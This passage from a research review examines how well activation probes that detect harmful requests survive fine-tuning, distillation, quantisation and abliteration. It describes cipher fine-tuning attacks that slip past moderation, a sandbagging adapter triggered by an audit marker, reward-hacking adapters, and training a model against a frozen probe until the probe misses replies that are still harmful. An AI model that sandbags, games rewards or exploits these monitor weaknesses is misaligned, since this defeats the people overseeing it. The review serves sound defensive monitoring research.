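Attaching an adapter at run time and merging it into the weights gave almost identical results. The median difference between matched cells was zero, and only three cells crossed the big-drop limit under one method but not the other. The drops in accuracy therefore come from the change in the weights, not from how the operator serves the adapter or any rounding when it is merged. Because the merged cells nearly duplicate the run-time ones, they add little independent evidence about fine-tuning.

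An unlucky training run could also have produced a misleading result, so Duan trained three safety adapters independently. Their median losses differed by at most 0.024, so no single run was responsible for the result, though a difference of that size could still push some cells across a limit of 0.05.

In a check on 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 of AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. A provider therefore can't avoid the problem just by monitoring responses instead of prompts.

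### Distilled and instruction-tuned models

Tsatsos took probes for four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. One was a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1. The other was the chat model that the base model's developer released.

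Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, dividing its 450 prompts into eight groups by type of question and always testing a probe on a group left out of its training. A second test used 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench, a benchmark for models that refuse too readily. The base-model probes had AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench, lower than on XSTest.

In the following table, "separation kept" compares the frozen probe with a new one fitted to the successor. The last column is cos θ, the share predicted from the angle alone.

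| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Change on XSTest | Change on OR-Bench | Separation kept | cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 | 98% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 | 88% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 | 95% | 86% |
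| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | chat | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 | 91% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | chat | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 | 90% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | chat | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | chat | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 | 99% | 96% |

None of the 16 changes comes near Duan's limit of a 0.05 loss, and most are gains. The XSTest results support similar accuracy but do not rule out a loss. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval extends to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the eight tests share most of their training data. The OR-Bench intervals do not have this problem, and they show one clear loss (0.015) and several clear gains.

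The rotation angle θ predicted these changes poorly. The four largest rotations came with XSTest changes between −0.011 and +0.010, and one of the smallest rotations came with the largest gain. All the distilled models kept more separation than cos θ predicts, but the chat models did so in only two of the four families.

Tsatsos constructed 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and found that distillation rotated them by similar amounts to the harmfulness direction. The harmfulness direction's rotation of about 30° is therefore not a sign that distillation affected harmfulness in particular. In every family, the direction for prompt length rotated more than the one for harmfulness.

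The increase in false alarms is more worrying. Tsatsos used the probes' default threshold of zero, which corresponds to an estimated 50% probability of harm. At this threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign when run on the base models. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them on the distilled models. AUROC on these prompts changed by at most 0.042, so it barely reflected the increase. These prompts are unusually difficult (the base-model probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions), and nobody had tuned the threshold for them.

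### Other transfers between related models

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared 12 smaller models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families, each with a base, a chat and an "abliterated" version, whose weights had been edited to remove the direction that controls refusals. The probe's direction was the average activation on 100 harmful prompts minus the average on 100 benign ones. Applying the base model's direction to the chat model gave the following results.

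| Family | Rotation | AUROC on the chat model: own direction | AUROC: base direction | Detection at 1% false positives: own direction | Detection: base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.975 | 0.973 | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.987 | 0.988 | 82% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.988 | 0.978 | 83% | 75% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.979 | 0.922 | 75% | 18% |

Results from three model families broadly match those of Tsatsos. In Gemma-3, however, the transferred direction missed more than four in five harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, despite an AUROC of 0.922, which would pass many tests. The threshold was already reset for each model, so a new one would not help. A direction fitted to the Gemma-3 chat model works well, so the model still separates harmful from harmless prompts, but along a different direction.

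Llorente-Saguer describes transfer as robust. The AUROC was at least 0.90 in all but two of the pairs tested, not in every pair as Llorente-Saguer states. Both exceptions were in Gemma-3, where the directions from the chat and abliterated versions scored 0.888 and 0.899 on the base model. In larger versions of Qwen3.5, up to 9 billion parameters, transferred directions had AUROCs within 0.008 of those for directions fitted to the target model, although detection at 4 billion parameters was 9 points lower.

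The abliterated models matter for misuse because someone who wants harmful answers has a reason to use one. Using the chat model's direction on its abliterated version lowered AUROC by at most 0.012. Detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 2 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model family. Refitting would have recovered little of this, since directions fitted to the abliterated models did only slightly better in Gemma-3 and slightly worse in the other three families. Most of the signal therefore remained after refusals were removed, but abliteration is a targeted edit to the weights, so these results are little guide to what happens when a customer fine-tunes on new examples.

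A different kind of probe gave mixed results. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained probes on base models to predict numerical answers to controversial questions that chat models often refuse, such as the average IQ of a country. They then applied the probes to the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-6B and compared the predictions with the answers those models gave when jailbroken. For many questions, particularly about countries, the base-model probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat models, but they often did much worse on questions about political figures and invented names. The study measured the correlation between predictions and answers, so its results can't be used to calculate how often probes lose a lot of accuracy.

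One apparently poor transfer result should be disregarded. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported an AUROC of only 0.70 to 0.72 when a probe for harmful responses was moved from a chat model to its base version. In November 2026, Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported.

### Why do the results disagree?

The three main studies differ in almost every part of their design.

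| | Duan | Tsatsos | Llorente-Saguer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe comes from | chat model | base model | base, chat or abliterated model |
| Change to the model | adapters, quantisation | distillation, instruction tuning | instruction tuning, removal of refusals |
| Tokens the probe reads | last token | average of the last eight | highest value of each coordinate across the prompt |
| Chat format | yes | no | no |
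| Layer | six fixed layers | chosen by validation | chosen by validation |
| AUROC before the change | 0.85–0.99 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.96–0.99 |

The **property monitored** is the best-supported explanation. Duan tested it by holding the models, updates and layers constant, and the share of big drops still varied sevenfold between properties. The refusal-compliance probe used XSTest, as Tsatsos did, and its median loss was only 0.005. So two studies with different models, updates and ways of reading the prompt both found that an XSTest probe usually keeps its accuracy. However, Duan's experiment does not separate the effect of the property from that of the dataset, because each property had its own prompts. Probes trained on harmfulness labels from WildGuardMix and XSTest had very different rates of big drops, even though the two sets of labels mark similar properties.

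**Starting accuracy (partly tested).** Across Duan's four properties, the lower the starting AUROC, the larger the median loss. Part of this pattern comes from the AUROC scale, which is compressed near 1. Under the normal model used earlier, a probe that starts at 0.993 has to lose 35% of its separation before its AUROC falls by 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. Converted to separation, the median losses are roughly 8% for refusal-compliance, 12% for both harmfulness and high-stakes, and 31% for privacy. This removes most of the apparent difference between the first three, but privacy still loses much more. Weak probes don't always lose accuracy, since the ones that Tsatsos moved all started below Duan's median harmfulness probe and kept theirs.

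**Layer choice probably matters little.** Duan counted all six layers, whereas a provider would normally use the one where the probe works best, so the failure rate could be inflated by layers that nobody would deploy. But the losses appeared in most of the layers. Tsatsos also tried a simpler probe at every layer of every model, and the worst loss was 0.030, so choosing a good layer does not explain why Tsatsos's probes survived.

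How much accuracy a probe loses after fine-tuning may depend on which tokens it reads. This is a conjecture, because no study has compared frozen probes with different pooling on the same fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning trains the model on replies, so it may alter activations more at the last token of a chat prompt, where the model is about to begin its reply, than elsewhere. Llorente-Saguer found that two directions for harmful prompts, one from the last token and one from the highest values across the prompt, were on average 73° apart at the same layer of the same model, so fine-tuning could disturb one without much affecting the other. The greater losses of Duan's response probes fit this conjecture, but the XSTest probe also read the last token and lost very little.

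Tsatsos and Llorente-Saguer mostly gave the models plain text so that base and chat versions would receive the same tokens. Chat models normally see special formatting around the user's message, and their fine-tuning examples usually include it. Plain text may therefore miss some of the change caused by fine-tuning, though this is conjecture. Llorente-Saguer found that adding the format raised a last-token probe's average detection at a 1% false-positive rate from 69% to 91%, but fitted and ran each probe on the same model, so whether the format makes a probe easier or harder to transfer is unknown. Deployed probes run on formatted conversations, so Duan's design is closer to practice in this respect.

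The kind of update may affect how much accuracy a probe loses, but this has been only partly tested. Quantisation clearly does less damage than fine-tuning, but the amount of fine-tuning does not explain the results. Distillation on 800,000 examples did less harm to Tsatsos's probes than a rank-16 adapter did to many of Duan's. One possible reason is that turning a base model into a chat or reasoning model makes harmful prompts easier to recognise. On all eight of Tsatsos's successor models, a newly fitted probe did better than the original probe had done on the base model. For Qwen2.5-14B, the original probe scored 0.899 on the base model and 0.926 on the chat model, where a new probe scored 0.951. The clearer signal in the chat model may have hidden a loss from rotation. There is no obvious reason why a customer's adapter for support tickets would provide the same benefit, although no experiment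 has tested this.

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested versions of the base models trained only by reinforcement learning. AUROC changed by no more than 0.002, but the activations were also almost identical to those of the base models, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. The run therefore could not test whether a probe stays accurate when its inputs change substantially.

Differences in model family may explain part of the disagreement between studies, though this is conjecture. Gemma models appear in several of the bad results. Gemma-3 was the only family whose direction transferred poorly in Llorente-Saguer's study, and the first version of Gemma was the exception in earlier work on reusing sparse autoencoders. Half of Duan's fine-tuned cells used Gemma-2, and Tsatsos tested no Gemma models. Model family can't explain all of the disagreement, because Duan found the same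 contrast between fine-tuning and quantisation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

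## Can one probe be built to work across many customised variants?

Refitting a probe for every customer would be laborious, so researchers have looked for probes that keep working on variants they were never fitted to. One approach fits a single probe to activations pooled from many variants. Another gives the probe a list of the activation's similarities to a fixed set of reference prompts instead of the raw activation. Both have given high accuracy on new variants. However, it is unclear how much of the pooled probes' accuracy comes from detecting harmful requests rather than detecting how the variant was trained.

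### Fitting a probe to many variants

Pooling should help because it steers the fit away from directions in which variants differ. Suppose the average activations of harmful and benign prompts differ by 2 along each of two coordinates, and activations within each class have a standard deviation of 1 along each. Fine-tuning shifts all of a variant's activations along the first coordinate, by an amount with a standard deviation of 3 across variants, and leaves the second coordinate unchanged. A probe fitted to the released model gives both coordinates equal weight and has an AUROC of 0.977 on that model. If the provider runs it on many variants and ranks all their prompts on one scale, as a common threshold requires, the AUROC falls to 0.80.

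With normally distributed activations, the best weights for the pooled data are proportional to

(Σ + T)⁻¹Δ

where Σ is the covariance within each class on a single variant, T is the covariance of the shifts between variants, and Δ is the difference between the harmful and benign means. In the example, T adds 9 to the variance of the first coordinate, so the pooled probe gives that coordinate a tenth of the weight of the second. Its AUROC across the variants is 0.93. On the released model it scores 0.94, so the provider gives up some accuracy there in return. The calculation assumes that every variant supplies both harmful and benign prompts.

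*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) provides the main test of pooling on harmful requests. It introduced the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR), which covers an attack in which a customer fine-tunes a model to understand an encoding and answer harmful questions written in it. The training file and later requests can look like gibberish or innocent text, so an ordinary content filter misses them. Running a probe on an unmodified copy of the model would avoid any change fine-tuning makes to the activations, but that copy may be unable to read an encoding only the variant has learned.

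The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct separately on each dataset, using rank-8 LoRA adapters. Some datasets were benign and covered general questions, instruction-following and protein biology. The others taught the model an encoding in two stages, first with harmless text and then with harmful questions and answers. The researchers chose a large model because smaller ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter version, reasoned too poorly in the encodings for the attack to work.

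The researchers fitted a linear probe to the last token's activations at layer 32, using four benign variants and four malicious ones. They then tested it on new prompts, new benign variants and variants trained on three encodings that were not used to fit the probe. One of these was a new version of an encoding used in the fitting, one resembled an encoding used in the fitting, and one came from a different family.

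They compared the probe with three alternatives. OpenAI's moderation service classified the text. A Claude Sonnet model, labelled "frontier model" below, judged the text with instructions to watch for encoded messages. In self-reflection, the fine-tuned model judged its own input with a similar instruction.

| Monitor | New version of a known encoding | Encoding similar to a known one | New family | Three new benign variants |
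|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled probe | 0.968 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.996–1.000 |
| Frontier model | 1.000 | 0.807 | 1.000 | 0.976–0.997 |
| Self-reflection | 0.997 | 0.885 | 0.997 | 0.991–0.997 |
| Moderation service | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.659–0.998 |

These figures are accuracies. Every prompt in the three encoding columns is harmful, so accuracy there is the share of harmful prompts caught. The probe's lowest accuracy was 0.968, compared with 0.885 for self-reflection and 0.807 for the frontier model, although both beat the probe on two of the three new encodings. The probe also needs far less computation than either. An attacker who controls the training data can weaken self-reflection by training the model to misjudge its own inputs.

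Results depended heavily on which examples were in the training pool. A probe fitted only to plain-text examples did poorly on encoded requests. Adding one family of encodings greatly improved accuracy, and further families helped less. Most of the middle layers gave similar results. The researchers did not test the probe against attackers who adapt to it.

### Detecting misuse or detecting the fine-tuning

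CIFR took its harmful training examples from malicious variants and its benign ones from benign variants. The two classes therefore differed in what the user asked and in how the model had been trained, and a probe could reach high accuracy by detecting only the difference in how the model had been trained.

A probe can do well on CIFR-style examples even if, within each variant, it scores harmful prompts no higher than benign ones. If its scores have a standard deviation of 1 on every variant and malicious fine-tuning raises all of a variant's scores by 6, a threshold halfway between the old and new averages classifies 99.9% of the examples correctly. The same threshold would flag 99.9% of harmless requests to a malicious variant, but these errors would not show up in a test without such requests.

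Fine-tuning leaves activation shifts large enough to make this a realistic worry. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an AI agent that could inspect a variant's average activation shift on unrelated text identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

A linear probe can also use the variants' average activation shifts to tell them apart. Let t₁ to t₈ be the average shifts of eight variants. If none of these vectors is a linear combination of the others, which is likely when activations have thousands of coordinates, there is a weight vector w for any desired values of w·t₁ to w·t₈. The probe can therefore score the malicious variants high and the benign ones low, whatever the prompts contain.

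High accuracy on variants in the pool is therefore weak evidence, and accuracy on new malicious variants is better because the fit never used their shifts. But CIFR's malicious variants all went through the same two training stages and drew on the same source of harmful examples, so their shifts could easily share a component.

### The benign-adapter control

*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead, in an experiment on a different property, sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. The researchers trained LoRA adapters that, when the prompt contained a marker announcing an audit, made Qwen2.5-3B fail maths problems it could otherwise solve. They fitted a probe to distinguish one adapter's activations from those of the original model, then froze the probe. It perfectly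 separated a retrained version of the adapter from the original model, with an AUROC of 1.000 on three fresh samples of 200 questions.

Soopal and colleagues then ran the same probe on two harmless adapters, trained the same way but without sandbagging. It flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of their examples. The probe responded to almost any adapter, but it would have looked ideal in a test that compared only the sandbagging adapter with the original model.

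Using harmless adapters as the negative examples fixed the problem only within a single training run. A probe fitted to one sandbagging adapter and its harmless twin again had an AUROC of 1.000, with at most 1.5% false positives. On three new pairs, trained with different random seeds, its AUROC was 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489. The first two values are far below 0.5, which means the probe usually scored the harmless adapter higher, so it must have relied on some accidental difference between the original pair.

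Pooling more pairs helped only a little. The researchers fitted a probe to four pairs and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each pair. They had decided beforehand that the method would pass if at least four of the five tests gave an AUROC of 0.9 or more and a false-positive rate of 10% or less. Only one test met this standard, and the highest false-positive rate was 65.5%. When the negatives included three kinds of harmless adapter, two of the five tests met it. The sandbagging training had failed in one of the five runs, but that could explain at most one of the bad results.

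This small experiment shows that a probe can have the fault and still score almost perfectly, even on a retrained adapter, and that adding harmless adapters to the training set may not remove it. It doesn't show that CIFR's probe has the same fault, because it used a single 3-billion-parameter model and concerned sandbagging, which is a model behaviour, whereas a misuse probe classifies requests.

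### Can CIFR rule this out?

CIFR includes part of the necessary control by sending the benign variants both harmful plain-text requests and ordinary questions. A probe that flags the harmful requests and passes the questions on the same variant must be responding to the prompts. But the accuracies published for each dataset do not separate out the harmful requests, and success on plain-text requests would be weak evidence of success on encoded ones.

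The control is missing for malicious variants. The researchers write that they "leave benign usage of a harmful fine-tune undefined", so those variants receive only encoded harmful prompts. CIFR therefore provides no false-positive rate for them, and its results can't show whether a probe detects harmful requests or malicious training. The omission also favours the frontier model, which was instructed to treat encoded content as unsafe. It could score 1.000 by flagging every encoded message, including harmless ones.

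The jump in accuracy after adding one family of encodings is also ambiguous. The researchers take it as a sign that the model represents harm independently of the encoding. But the malicious variants receive only encoded prompts, so the first encoded examples were also the first from malicious variants. Accuracy would have jumped in the same way if the probe had begun to respond to malicious training.

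*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* also looked for other directions that separate the classes. The researchers fitted one direction, removed what it explained, fitted another to the remainder, and repeated the process 500 times. About the first 100 directions each separated the classes almost perfectly. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the model represents harm in many directions. Another possible explanation is that the classes differed in the request, the encoding and the model's training all at once, which would also produce many separating directions.

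Adding some of these directions to the model's activations made it answer a hacking request that it would normally refuse, so those directions affect refusals. In the printed examples, however, either adding or subtracting enough of the leading direction made the model answer. If that direction simply ran from harmless to harmful, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects.

The missing test is to send the malicious variants harmless requests, both encoded and in plain text. The probe would be responding to the variant if it flagged both forms, and to the encoding if it flagged only the encoded requests. Harmless encoded text is already available from the first stage of malicious training.

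A provider might accept a probe that flags every request on a malicious variant, since such a variant has few legitimate users, but it would do better to run the probe once before release and reject the variant than to score every request. Distinguishing misuse from the effects of fine-tuning matters more for ordinary customers. A company might train a model on its own shorthand or product codes, and a probe that responded to this training would keep blocking its staff. If a variant serves both honest users and an occasional attacker, a probe that detects only the training can't tell them apart.

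### A monitor tested on mixed adapters

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used a similar design in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. For each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Falcon3), they trained one adapter on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. They passed activations from the last four layers through sparse autoencoders and trained linear classifiers to tell which adapter had produced the activations.

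The test used adapters that had played no part in fitting the monitor. Their training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a reward hack, and Wilhelm and colleagues compared its verdicts with the monitor's. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that were hacks (precision) with the share of hacks flagged (recall):

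F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

F1 ranged from 0.760 to 0.946 across the mixed adapters. This test is harder than CIFR's in one respect, because the reference labels describe individual answers rather than the adapter that produced them. However, the labels used for fitting only identified the adapter, which encourages the shortcut that Soopal and colleagues found.

The F1 scores do not rule out that shortcut. If 80% of an adapter's answers were hacks and the monitor flagged every answer, precision would be 0.8, recall 1 and F1 0.89. The monitor's average score also rose with the share of reward-hacking examples in the training data, but this would happen whether the monitor measured the behaviour or the training. Computing AUROC separately within each mixed adapter would help distinguish these explanations. Even a good result would be about detecting the model's conduct,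 which may transfer between adapters differently from detecting harmful requests.

### Describing activations by their similarity to anchors

The alternative to pooling keeps the original training set and changes what the probe reads. It uses relative representations, in which a fixed set of prompts called anchors acts as landmarks. In Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, each activation h(x) becomes a list of its angles to the activations of k anchors a₁ to a_k:

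r(x) = [s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(a_k))]

s(u, v) = arccos(u·v/(|u| |v|))

A logistic regression then takes r(x) as its input. Because r(x) has one number per anchor, it has the same length for every model, even when the models' activations differ in width.

In a two-dimensional example, three anchors have activations of length 1 that point at 0°, 60° and 120°. A harmful prompt's activation, also of length 1, points at 20°, so its angles to the anchors are 20°, 40° and 100°. If the probe's weights are −1, 0.5 and 0.5, the prompt scores −20 + 20 + 50 = 50. A benign prompt at 100° has angles of 100°, 40° and 20° and scores −70.

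| What happens to the harmful prompt | Angles to the three anchors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20°, 40°, 100° | 50 |
| Variant turns everything by 25°, anchors recomputed on the variant | 20°, 40°, 100° | 50 |
| Variant turns everything by 25°, anchors kept from the released model | 45°, 15°, 75° | 0 |
| Variant adds (0, 0.5) to everything, anchors recomputed | 15°, 28°, 68° | 33 |

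If a variant rotates every activation in the same way, or multiplies them all by the same positive number, the angles between activations and anchors stay exactly the same. For this to hold, the operator must rerun the anchor prompts through the variant, which requires no labels. Adding the same vector to every activation changes the angles because they are measured from the origin. Narrow fine-tuning often produces such a shift, so anchors don't fully protect against one of the most likely changes.

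Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's procedure to test anchored probes on fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used XSTest, the set of dangerous prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. They trained each probe on 315 prompts, which also served as the anchors, and tested it on the other 135. The adapters were trained on 256 or 512 examples, half of them ordinary replies and half refusals of unsafe requests.

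They tried a separate anchored probe for each of six layers, and another that joined the activations of all six layers into one vector before measuring the angles. The table gives the average change in AUROC. The ranges cover the two training set sizes, and the single-layer figures are averages over the six layers.

| Model | Change to the model | Ordinary probe, one layer | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers joined |
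|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8-bit quantisation | −0.023 | −0.023 | −0.003 |
| 3B | 4-bit quantisation | −0.036 | −0.026 | −0.003 |
| 3B | LoRA | −0.080 to −0.097 | −0.040 to −0.068 | −0.033 to −0.036 |
| 3B | QLoRA | −0.093 to −0.098 | −0.071 to −0.074 | −0.033 to −0.042 |
| 7B | 8-bit quantisation | −0.003 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| 7B | 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | −0.004 | +0.001 |
| 7B | LoRA | −0.051 to −0.081 | −0.065 to −0.130 | −0.003 to −0.004 |
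| 7B | QLoRA | −0.048 to −0.058 | −0.067 to −0.075 | −0.001 to −0.012 |

The six-layer anchored probe lost far less than the ordinary one in every fine-tuned case. It scored about 0.99 on both models before fine-tuning, and afterwards about 0.95 to 0.96 on the smaller model and at least 0.98 on the larger. The ordinary probes' losses are surprisingly large, since Duan's XSTest probes had a median loss of only 0.005 across all updates. The results may differ because the adapters had different training data, and because a few very bad layers can raise an average loss while barely changing a median. Even so, the result weakens the earlier impression that XSTest probes usually keep working after fine-tuning.

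Combining layers, rather than using anchors, may be what protects the six-layer probe. With a single layer, anchored probes did worse than ordinary ones on the fine-tuned 7B model, losing up to 0.130. Anchored probes showed a clear improvement only when they also combined six layers, and the comparison does not include an ordinary probe fitted to the same six layers joined together.

The rotation argument also can't explain the improvement. The results in the table use anchor activations stored from the released model, not recomputed on the variant. Recomputing them roughly halved the single-layer losses on the 7B model, as expected from the argument, but made the six-layer probe slightly or substantially worse in six of the eight fine-tuned cases. For example, its loss grew from 0.036 to 0.065 on the 3B model with 512 LoRA examples.

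When the anchors are fixed, an anchored probe is in fact close to an ordinary one. If the inputs are cosines instead of angles, and the probe has weights v₁ to v_k, its score before adding the constant is

Σ vᵢ (h(aᵢ)·h(x))/(|h(aᵢ)| |h(x)|) = w·h(x)/|h(x)|

with w = Σ vᵢ h(aᵢ)/|h(aᵢ)|. This is a linear probe on an activation scaled to length 1, whose weight vector has to be a combination of the anchors. Taking the angle adds a mild nonlinearity, which turned out to matter. With cosines, the six-layer probe's losses on the fine-tuned 3B model rose to between 0.063 and 0.077, past the limit of 0.05 that Bakker and Louizos used for a stale probe. A method whose success depends on this choice needs testing on more than two models.

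The evidence is also limited because all the adapters were trained to refuse unsafe requests, whereas a typical customer's adapter would be trained for something else. Each test set had about 75 benign prompts, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 1%. The fine-tuning results include only AUROC, not error rates at the original threshold.

Bakker and Louizos also gave anchored probes a much harder test, on models trained independently by different companies. They used every layer and recomputed the anchors on each model. The probes predicted whether a separate safety classifier would call a model's reply unsafe. Within a pool of six models, the AUROC on replies to prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, averaged 0.949 for probes fitted to the same model and 0.864 for probes transferred from another. Ordinary probes transferred between two models with activations of the same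 size performed no better than chance. On three models outside the pool, the AUROC of transferred anchored probes fell to between 0.575 and 0.792, but these estimates are imprecise because very few of those models' replies were unsafe. A fine-tuned variant is much closer to its released model than these models are to each other, so the results suggest that anchored probes can tolerate larger changes than a customer is likely to make, though not reliably.

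Comparing tokens with anchors adds little computation. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, comparing one token with 600 anchors takes about 157 million operations, roughly 1% of the model's own computation for that token. A probe that reads only the last token of a prompt makes this comparison once per prompt. If recomputing the anchors proves worthwhile, each new variant would also have to process the anchor prompts once.

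### What a convincing test would look like

A test of a cross-variant probe should hold out whole adapters and run both harmful and benign prompts through each one. Holding out only prompts is not enough because the probe may have learned the activation shifts caused by the adapters in its training set. The held-out adapters should differ from the training adapters in subject and training recipe as well as random seed, and some should be malicious. If an adapter trains the model to read an encoding, the test should also include harmless prompts in that encoding.

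The evaluator should calculate AUROC separately for each adapter. A constant shift in an adapter's probe scores cannot change that adapter's AUROC, but it can inflate an AUROC that compares harmful prompts on one adapter with benign prompts on another. The evaluator should also report error rates at one threshold shared by all adapters. An average over adapters could hide one customer whose harmless requests the probe nearly always flags, so the evaluator should report the worst adapter's results separately.

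An adapter that behaves differently for different users allows an even closer comparison. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, includes such an adapter, trained on Qwen3.6-27B. The adapted model steers questions about graphics processors towards a fictional cloud company when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, but behaves like the original model when the prompt describes a free customer. The weights are identical in both cases, so a probe that detects only the adapter should give similar scores. The system prompts differ, however, and running both through the original model would show how much that affects the scores. A misuse test could use the same design by sending closely matched harmful and harmless requests to the same adapter.

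The number of held-out adapters limits what a good result can establish. If a probe succeeds on all n adapters in a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of adapters where it fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That bound is 63% for three adapters, the number of new encodings in CIFR. It would have been 45% for the five training runs in the sandbagging study, even if every test had succeeded. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 adapters without a failure, and the result would apply only to customers whose adapters resemble those in the sample.

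## What happens when fine-tuning is aimed at the probe?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, whoever fine-tuned the model took no account of the probe. But a developer can use the probe's score in training to penalise the model when its activations look harmful, and a customer can try to produce a variant that the probe no longer catches. Researchers have studied the developer's case openly because this kind of training might make models safer, and their work provides the clearest evidence of what happens to a probe when fine-tuning targets it.

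Fine-tuning can badly damage a probe without being aimed at it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code generation, found that fine-tuning on harmful data turned the directions that represent harmfulness by 54.4° on average, compared with the 30° to 35° that Tsatsos measured after distillation. With a defence that preserved refusals, the average was 20.4°. In the round-cloud model used earlier, a frozen probe would capture only 58% of the available separation after a 54.4° turn, though Tsatsos's probes mostly kept more than that model predicts.

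Deception probes may fare even worse. According to a blog post by bigsnarfdude (2026), *The Probe Went Silent*, a study called the Obfuscation Atlas found that ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding task, with no penalty from any detector, cut the AUROC of deception probes on other subjects from 0.991 to 0.376. These figures are second-hand and don't concern misuse. Still, a provider that finds a badly broken probe on a variant shouldn't assume the customer attacked it.

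### Training a model against its own probe

The most detailed test is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. It is probably a later version of *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an ICML 2026 abstract with the same design and main findings, so the two count here as one study.

The researchers started with Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed, both of which answered most harmful requests. They fitted a linear probe at layer 19 to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones. Each model then generated replies to harmful and benign prompts, and they trained a LoRA adapter to lower the probe's scores on those replies. The training objective also kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions.

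The experiment compared three ways of handling the probe during the 50 training steps: keeping it frozen, training it further on the model's new activations after each step, and replacing it with a newly fitted probe after each step. In the table, harmfulness is the average score that an automatic judge gave to replies to 40 harmful prompts, from 0 for a useless reply to 1 for a fully helpful one. The AUROC columns are for a new linear probe fitted after training.

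| Probe during training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | New probe's AUROC, Mistral | New probe's AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero because the common shift described earlier moved the harmful activations across the probe's fixed boundary. The replies stayed harmful, so anyone relying on that probe would have wrongly concluded that the model was now safe.

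This outcome is unsurprising for a linear probe. The gradient of w·h + b with respect to the activation h is w for every token, so the penalty pushes the activations of all tokens that score too high in the same direction. The model can satisfy the penalty by shifting its activations in that direction on all replies, without treating harmful requests any differently.

Updating the probe prevents this evasion, because each update moves the boundary back between the two classes. By the end of training, the weights of the updated and refitted probes had rotated by up to about 90° from the original. The models also began to change the subject, give answers with no usable instructions or, especially in Mistral's case, produce broken text, but they refused outright in at most 1% of replies.

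A more complex detector made little difference if it stayed frozen. After training against a frozen nonlinear detector with 16 boundaries, the harmfulness scores were 0.67 for Mistral and 0.63 for Llama. With continuous updating, they were 0.01 and 0.05. New linear probes fitted to these models had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.87, slightly lower than before training.

### How much detection survives?

The new probes show that training against one detector does not necessarily hide harmfulness from all later detectors. But an AUROC of 0.88 is modest. Under the normal model used earlier, this means catching about 25% of harmful replies at a 1% false-positive rate, and the original probes were no better. On three other sources of text, the new probes scored between 0.91 and 1.00, at most 0.06 below probes fitted to the untrained models. These figures also use the best layer for each model. When the researchers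 refitted the probe from scratch throughout training, some later layers became harder to monitor.

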